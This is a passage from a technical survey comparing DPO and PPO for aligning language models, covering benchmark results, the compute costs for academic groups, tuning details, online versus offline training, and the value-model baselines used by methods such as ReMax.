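| Supervised fine-tuning, 10,000 instructions | 36.7% | 44.3% |

PPO raised the human win rate by nearly 11 points over the fine-tuned model and beat best-of-$n$ sampling by about 4 points. The standard error on each human win rate is about 1.7 points, so the 4-point lead could be partly due to chance. But the DPO paper used best-of-$n$ as a stand-in for PPO on Anthropic's dialogues, and if PPO had the same lead there, it would be enough to turn a narrow win for DPO into a draw or a loss.

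Longer answers explain part of PPO's gain. The fine-tuned model's responses averaged 278 characters and PPO's averaged 637. (The paper gives the second figure in tokens, which can't be right because it capped responses at 300 tokens.) The crowdworkers chose the longer of two responses 62% of the time. PPO's 7-billion-parameter model also had a higher win rate than ChatGPT, which won 52.9% of its comparisons against the same opponent. But Dubois and colleagues had told ChatGPT to keep its answers short. In a related test without that limit, ChatGPT won 89% of comparisons and the PPO model won 44%.

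#### The tuning PPO needed

Dubois and colleagues began with OpenAI's old public code but had to change it. Existing programs normalized the advantages within each minibatch, which made training unstable, so the team normalized them over all 512 responses in a step. They also initialized the value model from the reward model, which worked much better than initializing it from the fine-tuned language model.

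The KL coefficient needed separate tuning for each source of preferences. The chosen values were 0.02 for human preferences and 0.002 for simulated ones, even though the model and instructions were the same. The two reward models gave scores on different scales, so a penalty that suited one didn't suit the other.

Teams using PPO also had to know when to stop training. A full run was 390 steps, but the win rate peaked after 40 to 80 and then fell as the policy over-optimized the reward. Finding the peak requires judging several versions of the policy, and each evaluation with crowdworkers cost $242. Simulating the crowdworkers with a single GPT-4 prompt and no added noise didn't reproduce the decline, so a team that tested its recipe that way would have trained for too long.

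Once the recipe was known, PPO reached its peak in under two hours on eight A100s, or at most 16 GPU-hours, not counting the searches that produced the recipe. DPO took under three hours on four A100s, or at most 12 GPU-hours. The difference in computation was far smaller than in the summarization runs by Huang and colleagues, because this PPO run could stop after 20,000 to 40,000 responses instead of a million.

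#### What the tie with DPO means

Dubois and colleagues seem to have added DPO in a revision, since their paper came out in the same month as the DPO paper and its text still ranks PPO alone at the top. The tie between PPO and DPO at 46.8% is the closest thing to a neutral comparison from 2023, because the team had invented neither method and had made PPO work.

It probably understates DPO's performance a little, because the learning rate was 1e-5. That is ten times the default in the DPO paper and twenty times the 5e-7 that Lambert gave in Interconnects as an example of what DPO seemed to need.

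A bigger problem is that DPO was never tested with human preferences, so it is unknown whether it would have matched PPO's 55.1% win rate. The simulator is good for ranking methods. Among those tested with both simulated and human preferences, the two rankings had a rank correlation of 0.94. But the methods then need retraining on human data. A PPO model trained on the noisy simulated preferences won only 43% of comparisons judged by people, slightly less than the model it started from.

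### What a careful reader could conclude

By December 2023, DPO had beaten a tuned PPO on a small and rather easy task, had beaten a PPO summarizer of uncertain quality by a few points, and had tied with a well-run PPO according to simulated judges. These results are inconsistent with the idea that giving up reinforcement learning meant losing most of the benefit of preference data. Havrilla and colleagues got a similar result with another offline method, implicit language Q-learning, which learned from rewards of +1 for preferred responses and −1 for rejected ones. It came close to PPO using a small fraction of the computation, though they concluded that PPO still performed better.

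There was little evidence on how DPO compared with PPO in larger models. Rafailov and colleagues tested models of up to 6 billion parameters and left larger ones to future work. Tülu 2 later used DPO at 70 billion parameters, and Lambert wrote in Interconnects that forthcoming results would put that model roughly level with the original ChatGPT. DPO therefore worked at that size, but there was no PPO model trained on the same data for comparison.

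The 2023 comparisons suggested that DPO matched or beat the PPO that researchers outside the large labs could run, at up to about 6 billion parameters. That was nearly all a university group needed to know to choose a method. It was much weaker evidence that DPO was the better algorithm, and later comparisons with more carefully tuned PPO favored PPO.

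## Academic computing budgets and the spread of DPO

In 2024, a typical university researcher could use four GPUs for a few days at a time. Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (*$100K or 100 Days*, 2024) asked 50 academics at 35 institutions what hardware they could use for a single experiment or project. The best equipped could use four GPUs for weeks, or eight to sixteen for days. At the other extreme, a professor at a liberal arts college had a desktop computer with four 24 GB consumer cards. Few could rent more, since 85% had no budget for cloud computing. In addition, 41% said their institution's cluster couldn't run a single job across several machines.

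The survey was small and circulated by word of mouth and on social media, but larger studies have had similar results. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang et al., 2025) surveyed 229 first authors, examined 5,889 accepted papers from 2022 to 2024, and found that the median paper used four GPUs.

Newer figures show better hardware but few large clusters. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) collected hardware details from papers at three leading language-processing conferences. Only 11.7% of the 2025 papers that gave a GPU count used nine or more. The median paper's theoretical computing power rose about 14-fold between 2020 and 2025, to roughly that of four A100s. These figures include papers from companies, which tended to have more hardware, so the typical university group probably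 had less. Access was also uneven among universities. According to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026), the most research-intensive American universities (R1) accounted for about 71% of the users of shared national computing resources from 2014 to 2023.

### How many runs fit into a month

A machine with eight 80 GB A100s cost a little under $200,000 in 2024. In 30 days of continuous use, it provides 5,760 GPU-hours, more than most of the surveyed academics could get.

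*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) gives about 49 A100 GPU-hours for one DPO pass over HH-RLHF with Llama 2 7B. *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (Hu, Tao and colleagues, 2023) measured 730 A100 GPU-hours for PPO with an 8-billion-parameter model at Nvidia. The other rows use the timings already given for AlpacaFarm, DeepSpeed-Chat and OpenRLHF.

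| Run | GPU-hours | Runs in a month |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, 7B, one pass over HH-RLHF | 49 | 117 |
| DPO, 7B, AlpacaFarm | At most 12 | At least 480 |
| PPO, 8B, 100,000 responses, Nvidia's 2023 software | 730 | 7 |
| PPO, 7B, 100,000 responses, DeepSpeed-Chat | 371 | 15 |
| PPO, 7B, 100,000 responses, OpenRLHF | 204 | 28 |
| PPO, 6.7B, 132,000 responses, DeepSpeed-Chat with a 350-million-parameter reward model | 33 | 175 |
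| PPO, 7B, AlpacaFarm, stopped at its peak | At most 16 | At least 360 |

These counts assume that the machine is never idle, no run fails, and a run needs as many GPU-hours on eight GPUs as on the original hardware. The 371 and 204 hours are scaled up from the time for 1,024 prompts, with one response per prompt and A800s counted as A100s. The PPO rows exclude reward model training, which on HH-RLHF would take about three quarters of the computation of the DPO run, or 37 GPU-hours, but several PPO runs can share one reward model.

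The number of PPO runs varies about 50-fold, depending on the software, the size of the reward model and when training stops. Few outside teams in 2023 could count on the lowest costs in the table. DeepSpeed-Chat's fast timing was for OPT models, and AlpacaFarm's early stopping point came from a search that the table leaves out.

Nvidia's PPO run used a lot of compute partly by design. Hu and colleagues spread the 8-billion-parameter model over 96 GPUs to find problems that would affect much larger models, and they acknowledged that they hadn't optimized the system. They used the same software to train with an offline method called conditional alignment, which adds the reward model's score to the prompt and then fine-tunes as usual. This took 65 GPU-hours, including the scoring, and people ranked its answers about level with PPO's. PPO therefore took about eleven times as many GPU-hours on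 one team's software, though conditional alignment isn't DPO.

Online training still takes much more compute than DPO in 2026. In *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026), where all the training used LoRA adapters, three passes of DPO took about 33 hours on one H100. Three passes of GRPO, which has no value model, took about 80 hours on two to four H100s, or 160 to 320 GPU-hours. *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) reports a GRPO run with a 9-billion-parameter model that took 90 hours on 64 H100s. That is 5,760 GPU-hours, which is what an eight-GPU machine provides in a month. A smaller model would not have helped much, because the 0.8-billion-parameter version still took 61 hours.

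### The cost of a whole paper

Researchers need many training runs to publish a result. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* describes a modest procedure for Llama 2 7B. The researchers tried two learning rates and two batch sizes with one random seed, then used the best combination for two more seeds. That makes six DPO runs, or about 294 GPU-hours. They trained this model for only one pass, instead of the five they gave smaller models, because they lacked the computing power for more.

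Now suppose a paper compares a new method with two baselines, gives each of the three this treatment, and adds four ablations, which are runs that leave out one component at a time to see whether it matters. This takes 22 runs. With the costs per run from the table above, the training would take this long:

| | On eight GPUs | On four GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 6 days | 11 days |
| PPO, OpenRLHF | 23 days | 47 days |
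| PPO, Nvidia's 2023 software | 84 days | 167 days |

The median project in the survey by Hao and colleagues lasted 123 days. In that time, a group with four GPUs could have run the DPO experiments, found a mistake and run them all again, but with Nvidia's PPO software it would not have finished the first round. PPO results also need more seeds to be convincing, since two of the four 1-billion-parameter runs by Huang and colleagues collapsed without raising an error.

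Published papers probably understate these costs. Hao and colleagues could compare some papers with their first authors' own accounts, and 46% of those authors reported using more GPUs than the paper indicated. Some respondents suggested that the extra GPUs went to experiments left out of the paper.

A thorough study can require a lot of computing even with DPO. The hyperparameter study by Mahadik and colleagues used 11,849 H100 GPU-hours on a German academic supercomputer, including 3,395 for evaluation. One eight-GPU machine would need about two months to do the same work. If each training run had used four times as many GPU-hours, roughly the gap between DPO and PPO with OpenRLHF, that machine would need about six and a half months. At Nvidia's ratio of eleven, it would need 17 months.

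Including evaluation narrows the compute gap somewhat, because testing a model takes the same number of GPU-hours however it was trained. In *Overlap, Unique and Conflict*, testing one model on all four tasks took 36 to 44 hours on one H100, longer than DPO training. GRPO used 5 to 10 times as many GPU-hours as DPO for training, but only about 3 to 5 times as many with evaluation included.

### New losses in a few lines of code

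The low cost of a DPO run made it easy to test new loss functions. If $m$ is the difference between a pair's two log-ratios, the DPO loss is $-\log\sigma(\beta m)$, and trying another function of $m$ means changing one line. IPO, the method in the Google DeepMind theory paper that Mitchell was answering in November 2023, uses

$$\Big(\beta m-\tfrac{1}{2}\Big)^2.$$

In the worked example from the first section, $\beta m$ was 0.3, which gives a DPO loss of 0.554 and an IPO loss of 0.04. The DPO loss keeps falling however large $m$ becomes, so training can always lower it by pushing the two responses further apart. The IPO loss reaches zero at $\beta m=0.5$. Past that point, training pulls the responses back together, which limits overfitting.

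SimPO takes a few more lines of code. It divides each response's log-probability by its length, drops the reference model, and requires the chosen response to outscore the rejected one by a set margin. KTO learns from single responses marked good or bad instead of pairs. A researcher who already has a DPO program and a preference dataset can test any of these overnight. Changing the loss of an online method can be just as easy, but the researcher then has to generate and score new responses for every test.

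Variants of DPO spread within weeks. By early December 2023, TRL and the original DPO code both included IPO, as Lambert noted in Interconnects. On 1 December Archit Sharma, a co-author of the DPO paper, posted win rates for DPO, IPO and conservative DPO, which assumes that a fixed share of the labels is wrong. All three did about equally well on Anthropic's dialogues. The next day, Mitchell posted results on answer length. Lambert thought the open community was now adopting RLHF methods as fast as it had adopted instruction tuning that summer.

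By September 2025, when the coverage of the survey by Xiao and colleagues ends, there were enough DPO variants to need sorting by research question. Their table, which they present as a partial list, gives formulas for about 20 alternatives to the original DPO loss. Two methods share the name cDPO. One is conservative DPO, and the other puts extra weight on the tokens most responsible for a wrong answer.

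### Wider access and a narrower literature

DPO arguably let many more people do research on preferences. On four A100s, the 49 GPU-hour DPO run takes about half a day, so a typical academic could finish several before giving the GPUs back. Nvidia's PPO run would not have fit in memory on the same hardware, and would have taken more than a week if it had. Because DPO needs little compute, outsiders could also check the method as well as use it. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* is a critical study, and Mahadik and colleagues published scores for all their checkpoints so that others could study tuning without training anything.

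Even for DPO, the professor with four consumer cards would have needed adapters, because the cards had 96 GB of memory in total and training all the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model takes 112 GB. At 70 billion parameters, DPO was beyond almost every university group, since by the same count the policy alone takes 1,120 GB, nearly twice the memory of an eight-GPU machine. *Tulu 3* (2024) reports saving memory in DPO at that size by storing the reference probabilities in advance and processing the chosen and rejected responses separately.

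Researchers may instead have studied what their computing budgets allowed them to test. The clearest example comes from the Allen Institute for AI, which had far more computing power than most universities. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* compares 14 preference datasets using DPO but only five using PPO, with the larger ones cut to 60,908 pairs to save computation. Much of what the study found about preference data therefore rests on DPO alone. The shortcut probably did little harm, because both methods ranked the five datasets in the same order by average score, though establishing this required running PPO.

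In December 2023, Lambert wrote that small changes to DPO mattered less than data and experiments. He thought testing his list of open questions about DPO and reinforcement learning would be "compute-heavy" but wouldn't require particularly new insights. Such work suits a company better than a doctoral student, who has few GPUs and needs a new idea to publish. Work on infrastructure could have made online methods cheaper, but it also attracted few papers. Hao and colleagues found that 47.4% of the papers they examined on large pretrained models focused on algorithms and 1.5% on toolkits or other infrastructure.

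Academics still worked on online methods, though. Stanford researchers built AlpacaFarm, and university researchers worked with ByteDance on PPO-max and, at the University of Hong Kong, on verl. Many DPO variants also went back to generating responses during training. OPTune, for example, reports that generation took about 70% of the training time, so it regenerates only the responses with low rewards. The shortage of computing power influenced the design of online methods as well as the choice between online and offline ones.

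Computing power may not have been the main constraint on research. *Resource Democratization*, by Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, reports a survey of American AI researchers and presents the answers as contrary to the popular view that it is. Chen and colleagues also found only a weak link between computing power and a paper's influence. Ten times as much GPU capacity was associated with a rise of about 3.5 percentage points in a paper's citation rank. But they ranked each paper against others on the same topic from the same year, so their comparison can't detect whether a shortage of GPUs leads researchers to choose topics that need less computing.

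DPO's popularity is weak evidence that it was the better algorithm, because its experiments were much cheaper than PPO's. With equal budgets, researchers using DPO could complete about four times as many runs as those using PPO with OpenRLHF, and about 15 times as many as those using Nvidia's 2023 software. They would publish more papers and find good settings sooner even if the two methods were equally good. Adoption does show that DPO worked well enough to be useful, since even a cheap method would not have produced models like Zephyr if it usually failed. The number of DPO variants is even weaker evidence of progress. IPO and conservative DPO were easy to propose and quick to test, but neither clearly improved on the original in the December 2023 comparison.

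## Comparisons with carefully tuned PPO

In 2023, most PPO baselines were small, weak or missing. In April 2024, Xu and colleagues, mostly at Tsinghua University, tested how well PPO could perform. They compared it with DPO on two dialogue tasks and two programming tasks, using models of up to 34 billion parameters. According to their abstract, PPO surpassed other alignment methods "in all cases". Most, but not all, of their results support this.

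### Dialogue and safety

The first task used Llama 2 7B and Anthropic's HH-RLHF data. A public OpenAssistant reward model that was not used in training scored the answers. The fine-tuned starting model averaged 0.532, DPO 0.611 and PPO 0.718. Iterative DPO reached 0.678, closing about 60% of the gap between DPO and PPO.

GPT-4 also compared PPO's and DPO's answers to 100 prompts directly and chose PPO's 42 times and DPO's 30 times, with 28 ties. Two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five. Human judges favored PPO by 45% to 29%, which makes a real difference more likely.

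The second task, SafeRLHF, has separate labels for helpfulness and safety. Xu and colleagues preferred the more helpful response if both were safe, and the safer one otherwise. These are their main results for Llama 2 7B, with helpfulness measured against the model that the dataset's creators released:

| | Helpfulness | Safe responses |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | −2.12 | 52.1% |
| DPO | −2.86 | 95.8% |
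| Iterative DPO | −2.96 | 99.9% |
| PPO | +1.69 | 99.5% |

Iterative DPO was slightly safer than PPO but much less helpful. However, the DPO result comes from a run on filtered data, which excluded pairs whose responses were both safe or both unsafe, while the PPO result comes from the full data. When the researchers filtered PPO's data the same way, its helpfulness fell to −8.04 and its safety rate to 94.9%, both worse than DPO's. The reward model had learned only about safety, and the policy learned to decline questions.

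DPO depended more than PPO on the model it started from. Starting from a model fine-tuned on general instructions, DPO gave safe responses 55.4% of the time. This rose to 71.8% when the starting model was also fine-tuned on safe responses from the dataset. PPO's rates from the same two starting models were 99.5% and 99.6%.

### Programming problems

APPS and CodeContests are collections of competition problems with test cases, so the experiments needed no trained reward model. On APPS, PPO received a reward of 10 for a program that passed every test and 0 for any other. Iterative DPO sampled five programs per problem from the policy and used the tests to label each one correct or incorrect. If all five failed, a correct solution from the dataset served as the preferred response.

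The table shows the share of introductory APPS problems that Code Llama models solved with five attempts:

| | 7B | 13B | 34B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 30.0% | 33.7% | 38.6% |
| Iterative DPO | 20.9% | 33.0% | 34.2% |
| PPO | 29.4% | 36.4% | 44.4% |

PPO didn't improve the 7B model, but its gain over fine-tuning grew with model size. On the hardest problems, PPO raised the 34B model's score from 3.9% to 9.1%. Every model did worse with iterative DPO than with fine-tuning alone.

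On CodeContests, a harder benchmark, a model writes 1,000 programs per problem, filters them with the public tests and submits ten for the hidden tests. With PPO, Code Llama 34B solved a record 22.4% of the test problems, against 16.4% for the 41-billion-parameter version of AlphaCode, an earlier system for programming contests. Much of that result came from the starting model, since the fine-tuned Code Llama already solved 15.2% before PPO. On the validation problems, AlphaCode was ahead, with 21.0% to PPO's 19.7%.

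DPO solved none of the CodeContests problems, and iterative DPO solved 3.2%. After one pass over correct and incorrect programs from the dataset, the DPO model wrote meaningless code. DPO allows this failure because its loss can fall even while the probabilities of both responses collapse. The result is hard to treat as a measure of DPO at its best, though, because a run that changed the model less would presumably have stayed closer to the starting model's 15.2%.

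### Three changes to PPO

Xu and colleagues built their PPO on DeepSpeed-Chat and credit three techniques for its performance: normalizing the advantages, using larger batches (512 responses by default, up from 64 in their baseline), and letting the reference model slowly follow the policy. After an update, the reference model's weights become a weighted average of their old values and the policy's, so the KL penalty restrains the policy's recent movement more than its total distance from the fine-tuned model.

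Each row of this table adds one technique to the row above. The dialogue model has 7 billion parameters and the programming models have 34 billion.

| | HH-RLHF reward | APPS, introductory | APPS, competition | CodeContests, 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.532 | 38.6% | 3.9% | 12.0% |
| Baseline PPO | 0.706 | 18.0% | 1.1% | 7.7% |
| + normalized advantages | 0.716 | 38.1% | 4.6% | 15.4% |
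| + large batch | 0.716 | 42.3% | 7.5% | 19.6% |
| + moving reference model | 0.718 | 44.4% | 9.1% | 21.4% |

On programming, this is about the strongest evidence one could expect for the tooling explanation. A team that ran the baseline would have seen PPO halve its model's score on easy problems, and might well have blamed reinforcement learning. Two of the three remedies were already common in other areas of reinforcement learning.

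On dialogue, the three techniques together added only 0.012. Baseline PPO was already far ahead of DPO without them, so leaving out such techniques can't explain why other groups had struggled to get good dialogue models from PPO.

The moving reference model is also safer for programming than for dialogue. It lets the policy move further from its starting point, which is dangerous when a learned reward model becomes unreliable far from that point. Test cases score a program the same way however far the policy has moved.

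DPO received less tuning than PPO. Xu and colleagues kept its learning rate at 1e-6, the default in the DPO paper, searched over batch sizes, and tried β values of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 on two tasks. On programming, they trained PPO for 16 passes over the problems and kept the checkpoint with the best validation score, but stopped DPO after one pass because it was getting worse. The programming results show that PPO can succeed where a standard DPO recipe fails, but the size of the gap partly reflects the extra tuning PPO received.

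### The theorem about DPO's solutions

Xu and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect PPO to do better. According to their theorem, every policy that PPO could reach by fitting a reward model to a dataset and optimizing it perfectly also minimizes the DPO loss on that dataset, but some policies that minimize the DPO loss could not be reached by PPO in this way.

The proof that PPO's solutions are a subset of DPO's reuses the DPO derivation. Every policy $\pi$ defines a reward $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, and the policy's DPO loss equals the reward-model loss of that reward, so the two losses have the same minimum. A PPO solution is the optimal policy for a reward that reaches this minimum, so it also minimizes the DPO loss. If PPO can exploit a flaw in a fitted reward model, DPO can therefore arrive at the same bad policy.

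The proof that DPO can reach a larger set of policies than PPO uses the three-response example from the second section. In that example, a bad policy with probabilities 0.1, 0 and 0.9 minimizes the DPO loss, but PPO can't reach it because the reference model never writes the third response.

A real language model gives every response some probability, however small. Suppose the third response has a reference probability of 0.001 and the others 0.4995 each. With $\beta=0.1$, the bad policy is optimal for PPO if the reward model rates the third response above the first by

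$$r_3-r_1=0.1\times\log\frac{0.9/0.001}{0.1/0.4995}\approx 0.84.$$

The second response then needs a probability just above zero and a very low reward. Nobody compared the third response with anything, so its score does not affect the reward-model loss. PPO could therefore end up with exactly the policy the example was meant to exclude.

The same holds whenever the reference model and a DPO solution give every response a positive probability. The solution's implied reward is then finite everywhere and fits the comparisons just as well. The solution is the best policy for that reward, so it also belongs to PPO's set. The theorem's "strictly" therefore does not apply to such models.

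The KL penalty does give some protection against reward errors on rare responses. If the reference probability of the third response is one in a million, the reward error has to be 1.53 instead of 0.84. At $10^{-30}$ it has to be about 7.1. Each tenfold drop in probability adds only 0.23, so the penalty discourages unlikely text without ruling it out.

The remaining difference is in training. When PPO's policy starts to write the third response, the reward model scores it and the KL penalty counts against it, whereas DPO never samples it. In a toy experiment with eight prompts and eight responses, Xu and colleagues found that DPO raised the probability of one response missing from the data from 0.11 to 0.23. PPO kept such responses rare even though its reward model also overrated some of them. The experiment is more relevant to language models than the theorem because its reference model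 could produce the missing responses, but its networks were tiny.

### Data, algorithm, reward model and prompts

Ivison, Wang and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington made a broader comparison in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. Lambert was one of them. They began with the supervised version of Tülu 2 13B and changed one ingredient at a time, scoring each model on 11 benchmarks. The average rose and fell as follows:

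| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 56.8 |
| DPO on UltraFeedback, the best of 14 datasets | 61.0 |
| PPO on the same data, with a 13B reward model | 62.2 |
| PPO with a 70B reward model | 62.8 |
| The same, with extra mathematics and programming prompts | 62.4 |

Data had the largest effect. With DPO, the worst of the 14 datasets lowered the average to 51.5, so choosing the right data mattered several times as much as choosing PPO. UltraFeedback consists of responses from many models, which GPT-4 rated separately on qualities such as helpfulness.

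PPO beat DPO on all five datasets where the researchers tried both, by 0.1 to 1.2 points. The average lead of 0.7 points was statistically significant. On average, PPO scored 2.9 points higher than DPO in programming, 2.3 higher in safety and 1.3 higher in reasoning, but 2.5 lower in truthfulness. Several of these averages depend heavily on a single dataset. Nearly all of the safety gain comes from Chatbot Arena conversations, where DPO seriously damaged safety and PPO damaged it less. PPO's models were also much more likely to reason step by step on mathematics problems, which may explain some of the gain in reasoning.

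A lead of this size is close to the variation between runs. In the appendix, the set-up that had scored 62.2 on UltraFeedback scored 61.7 in another run. That run took 60 hours, over 95% of it spent generating text. When the researchers generated 512 responses at a time instead of 64, training took 12 hours and the score fell to 61.1, about the same as DPO's 61.0.

Xu and colleagues did find a benefit in large batches, but the two teams used them differently. Ivison and colleagues still updated on 64 responses at a time, so they made eight updates per batch, and the later ones learned from responses generated by an outdated policy. Xu's team split its 512 responses into four groups, so each update averaged over more responses than the whole baseline batch contained.

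Better reward models helped PPO less than expected. Choosing the best of 16 responses improved the fine-tuned model by 5.8 points with the 13B reward model and by 10.3 with the 70B one. In PPO, the larger reward model added only 0.6 points, mostly from school mathematics, where accuracy rose from 53% to 58%. Training on prompts from the mathematics benchmark's own training set raised accuracy to 62%, compared with 46% before preference training. DPO can't use unlabelled prompts in this way. But a general mixture with more mathematics and programming didn't help, as the last row of the table shows.

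Ivison and colleagues tuned both methods, trying three learning rates and three values of β for DPO, and several KL coefficients and batch sizes for PPO. When they repeated the comparison on Llama 3 8B with the same settings, DPO averaged 64.1 and PPO averaged 64.9. (One sentence in the paper reverses the order.) The 70B reward model raised PPO's score to 65.8. On the 13B model, PPO took three days on a large TPU pod, plus ten hours for the reward model, while DPO took nine hours.

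### Online and offline training with the same loss

PPO and DPO differ both in their losses and in where their training responses come from. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) removed the difference in loss by using IPO for both online and offline training. Offline IPO used a fixed set of response pairs, while online IPO used pairs newly generated by the current policy and labelled by a preference model trained on the fixed set. An 11-billion-parameter model stood in for human judgement, and most policies had 770 million parameters.

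On all four datasets, online training reached a higher peak win rate than offline training, and it generally did better at the same KL divergence from the starting model. The difference was larger for summaries and helpfulness than for harmlessness and Chatbot Arena conversations. Both methods eventually over-optimized. The comparison favored offline training in one respect, because the researchers at Google DeepMind pooled offline runs with many settings but used a single configuration online.

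They then tested possible reasons for the gap:

- If online training wins because it sees more varied responses, an offline run on the same responses should catch up. They saved everything an online run had generated, shuffled it and trained on it offline. This helped little, except on Chatbot Arena.
- If the fixed pairs are simply too poor, pairs written by a strong policy should help. Offline training on such pairs barely improved on the starting model.
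- If the loss is at fault, imitating only the better response in each pair should remove the gap. The gap remained on most tasks, though with this loss the shuffled online data did nearly as well as online training.
- If larger models don't need fresh samples, the gap should vanish with size. It shrank slowly up to 11 billion parameters and didn't close.

Offline training improved most when at least one response in each pair came from the starting model. This means the data needs to resemble what the policy generates, so new data is needed as the policy changes. Tang and colleagues therefore don't conclude that offline losses must fail, since regularly refreshing the dataset makes the training effectively online.

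Online IPO has neither a value model nor PPO's clipped update. Its success suggests that much of PPO's lead over DPO comes from learning on fresh responses, which other algorithms can do too. This fits the simplification explanation better than the tooling explanation. The result doesn't show that online IPO would match PPO, because the experiments didn't include PPO.

### The accuracy of DPO's implicit reward

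PPO's lead may also come from a more accurate reward signal. Huang and colleagues found that DPO's implicit reward was less accurate than a separate reward model on a validation set. That set was a demanding test of generalization because its pairs of summaries came from 241 combinations of the systems that wrote them, compared with 47 in the training set.

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, found the same pattern more widely. DPO's implicit reward fitted the training data about as well as an explicit reward model, but on five kinds of unfamiliar data its accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% at worst. They recommend a separate reward model for labelling new pairs in iterative DPO. Tang and colleagues likewise found their preference model more accurate than policies of the same size, and suspect that judging a response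 through the probabilities of all its tokens is harder to learn than producing one score.

However, a model that judges responses poorly can still write good ones. Among the offline runs by Tang and colleagues, accuracy on preference pairs had little relation to the quality of the responses. Their online policies wrote better responses than the offline ones but did no better than chance at classifying the original pairs. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) also separates the weak generalization of implicit rewards from the question of whether DPO or RLHF trains the better policy. The accuracy results are a good reason not to use a DPO model as a judge, but they are only indirect evidence about the quality of its answers.

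### Meta's choice of DPO for Llama 3

Meta's decision to use DPO for Llama 3, a family of models with up to 405 billion parameters, is the hardest fact to reconcile with the tooling explanation. The survey *LLMs4All* (2025) reports that Meta also explored PPO and found that DPO needed less computation for large models and performed better. Meta had already used PPO for Llama 2's chat models, and few organizations had more hardware, so neither inexperience nor a lack of hardware can explain the choice.

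The survey gives no figures, so readers can't tell how large the difference was or how much tuning each method received. Meta's DPO also may not have been fully offline. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes regularly refreshed comparisons for the image version, which supply much of what the fixed datasets in these studies lacked.

Computation may also explain why Meta's experience differed from the academic results. Xu and colleagues and Ivison and colleagues both let PPO use more computation than DPO on the same problems or preference data. At 405 billion parameters, a team could use the computation that DPO saves for more data and more rounds of training, which might matter more than a point or so on a benchmark average. However, the survey by Xiao and colleagues indicates that later evidence hasn't settled the question in Meta's favor.

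### Size of the gap and who tuned what

Positive gaps favor PPO or online training.

| Study | Model size | Task | Gap | Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 7B | HH-RLHF dialogue | +0.107 in reward over DPO, +0.040 over iterative DPO | PPO extensively; DPO's batch size and β |
| Xu and colleagues | 7B (Llama 2) | SafeRLHF | +3.7 points in safety over DPO, −0.4 against iterative DPO; more helpful than both | As above, with different data filtering for PPO and DPO |
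| Xu and colleagues | 7B, 13B, 34B | APPS, introductory problems | +8.5, +3.4 and +10.2 points over iterative DPO | PPO extensively; DPO's batch size, with β also varied at 13B |
| Xu and colleagues | 34B | CodeContests | +22.4 points over DPO, +19.2 over iterative DPO | PPO extensively; DPO's batch size |
| *Unpacking DPO and PPO* | 13B | 11 benchmarks, five training datasets | +0.7 points on average | Both methods, in pilot runs |
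| *Unpacking DPO and PPO* | 8B | 11 benchmarks | +0.8 points with an 8B reward model, +1.7 with a 70B one | Settings carried over from the 13B model |
| Tang and colleagues | 0.77B to 11B | Summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness, chat | Higher peak for online IPO on all four at 0.77B; plotted only | Offline widely; online one configuration, tuned earlier on summaries |
| Meta, according to *LLMs4All* | Up to 405B | Llama 3 alignment | DPO ahead; no figure | Not reported |

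## Whether the value model was needed

PPO's lead over DPO in these comparisons doesn't show that PPO needed all of its parts. Online IPO did well without a value model, which takes up most of PPO's extra memory. The value model supplies PPO's baseline, and when λ is below 1, its predictions also stand in for part of the reward.

### The baseline in the DPO paper's argument

Rafailov and colleagues traced PPO's instability to the baseline, because the gradients can be very noisy without one and a value model that supplies one can be hard to train. In the DPO derivation, the normalizing term $\beta\log Z(x)$ serves as the baseline.

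An invented example shows where the noise comes from. A policy has two possible responses to a prompt, with rewards of 8 and 7, and produces each with probability 0.5. Training adjusts the log-odds of the first response. It estimates the gradient from one sampled response by subtracting a baseline $b$ from the reward, then multiplying by +0.5 for the first response or −0.5 for the second.

| Baseline | Estimate from the first response | Estimate from the second response | Average |
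|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +4 | −3.5 | +0.25 |
| 6 | +1 | −0.5 | +0.25 |
| 7.5 | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 |

Without a baseline, half of the samples push the policy hard in the wrong direction. With a baseline of 7.5, every sample gives the right answer. Even the poor baseline of 6 removes most of the noise and leaves the average alone, because

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[b\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]=b\,\nabla\sum_y\pi(y\mid x)=b\,\nabla 1=0$$

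for any $b$ that doesn't depend on the sampled response.

At the start of training, a rough estimate of the policy's current average reward would be a better baseline than the exact normalizer. A policy's average reward after the KL penalty is $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, which equals the normalizer only once the policy reaches the optimum. If half of the reference model's responses have a reward of 1 and the rest 0, then at $\beta=0.05$ the normalizer is 0.97, while the average reward at the start is 0.5.

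The argument also requires only one number per prompt, whereas PPO's value model makes a prediction at every token. If a low-compute estimate of that number works, the argument counts against training a value model but not against reinforcement learning.

### ReMax, RLOO and GRPO

Three methods use such an estimate. They still generate responses during training and score them with a reward model or a checker, but they give every token in a response the same advantage.

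Li and colleagues' ReMax generates a second response to each prompt by always picking the most likely next token, and uses the reward of this "greedy" response as the baseline. They wanted a baseline that adapts to the prompt because rewards differed so much between prompts, ranging from −14.25 to 7.25 in one small batch with Llama 2 7B.

ReMax proves that the greedy baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged, but its proof that the baseline reduces noise covers only a choice between two responses. In that case, the baseline always reduces noise while the better response has a probability of at most one half, but it can increase noise later in training. ReMax suggests that this increase may be useful, since slower learning at that stage could limit over-optimization.

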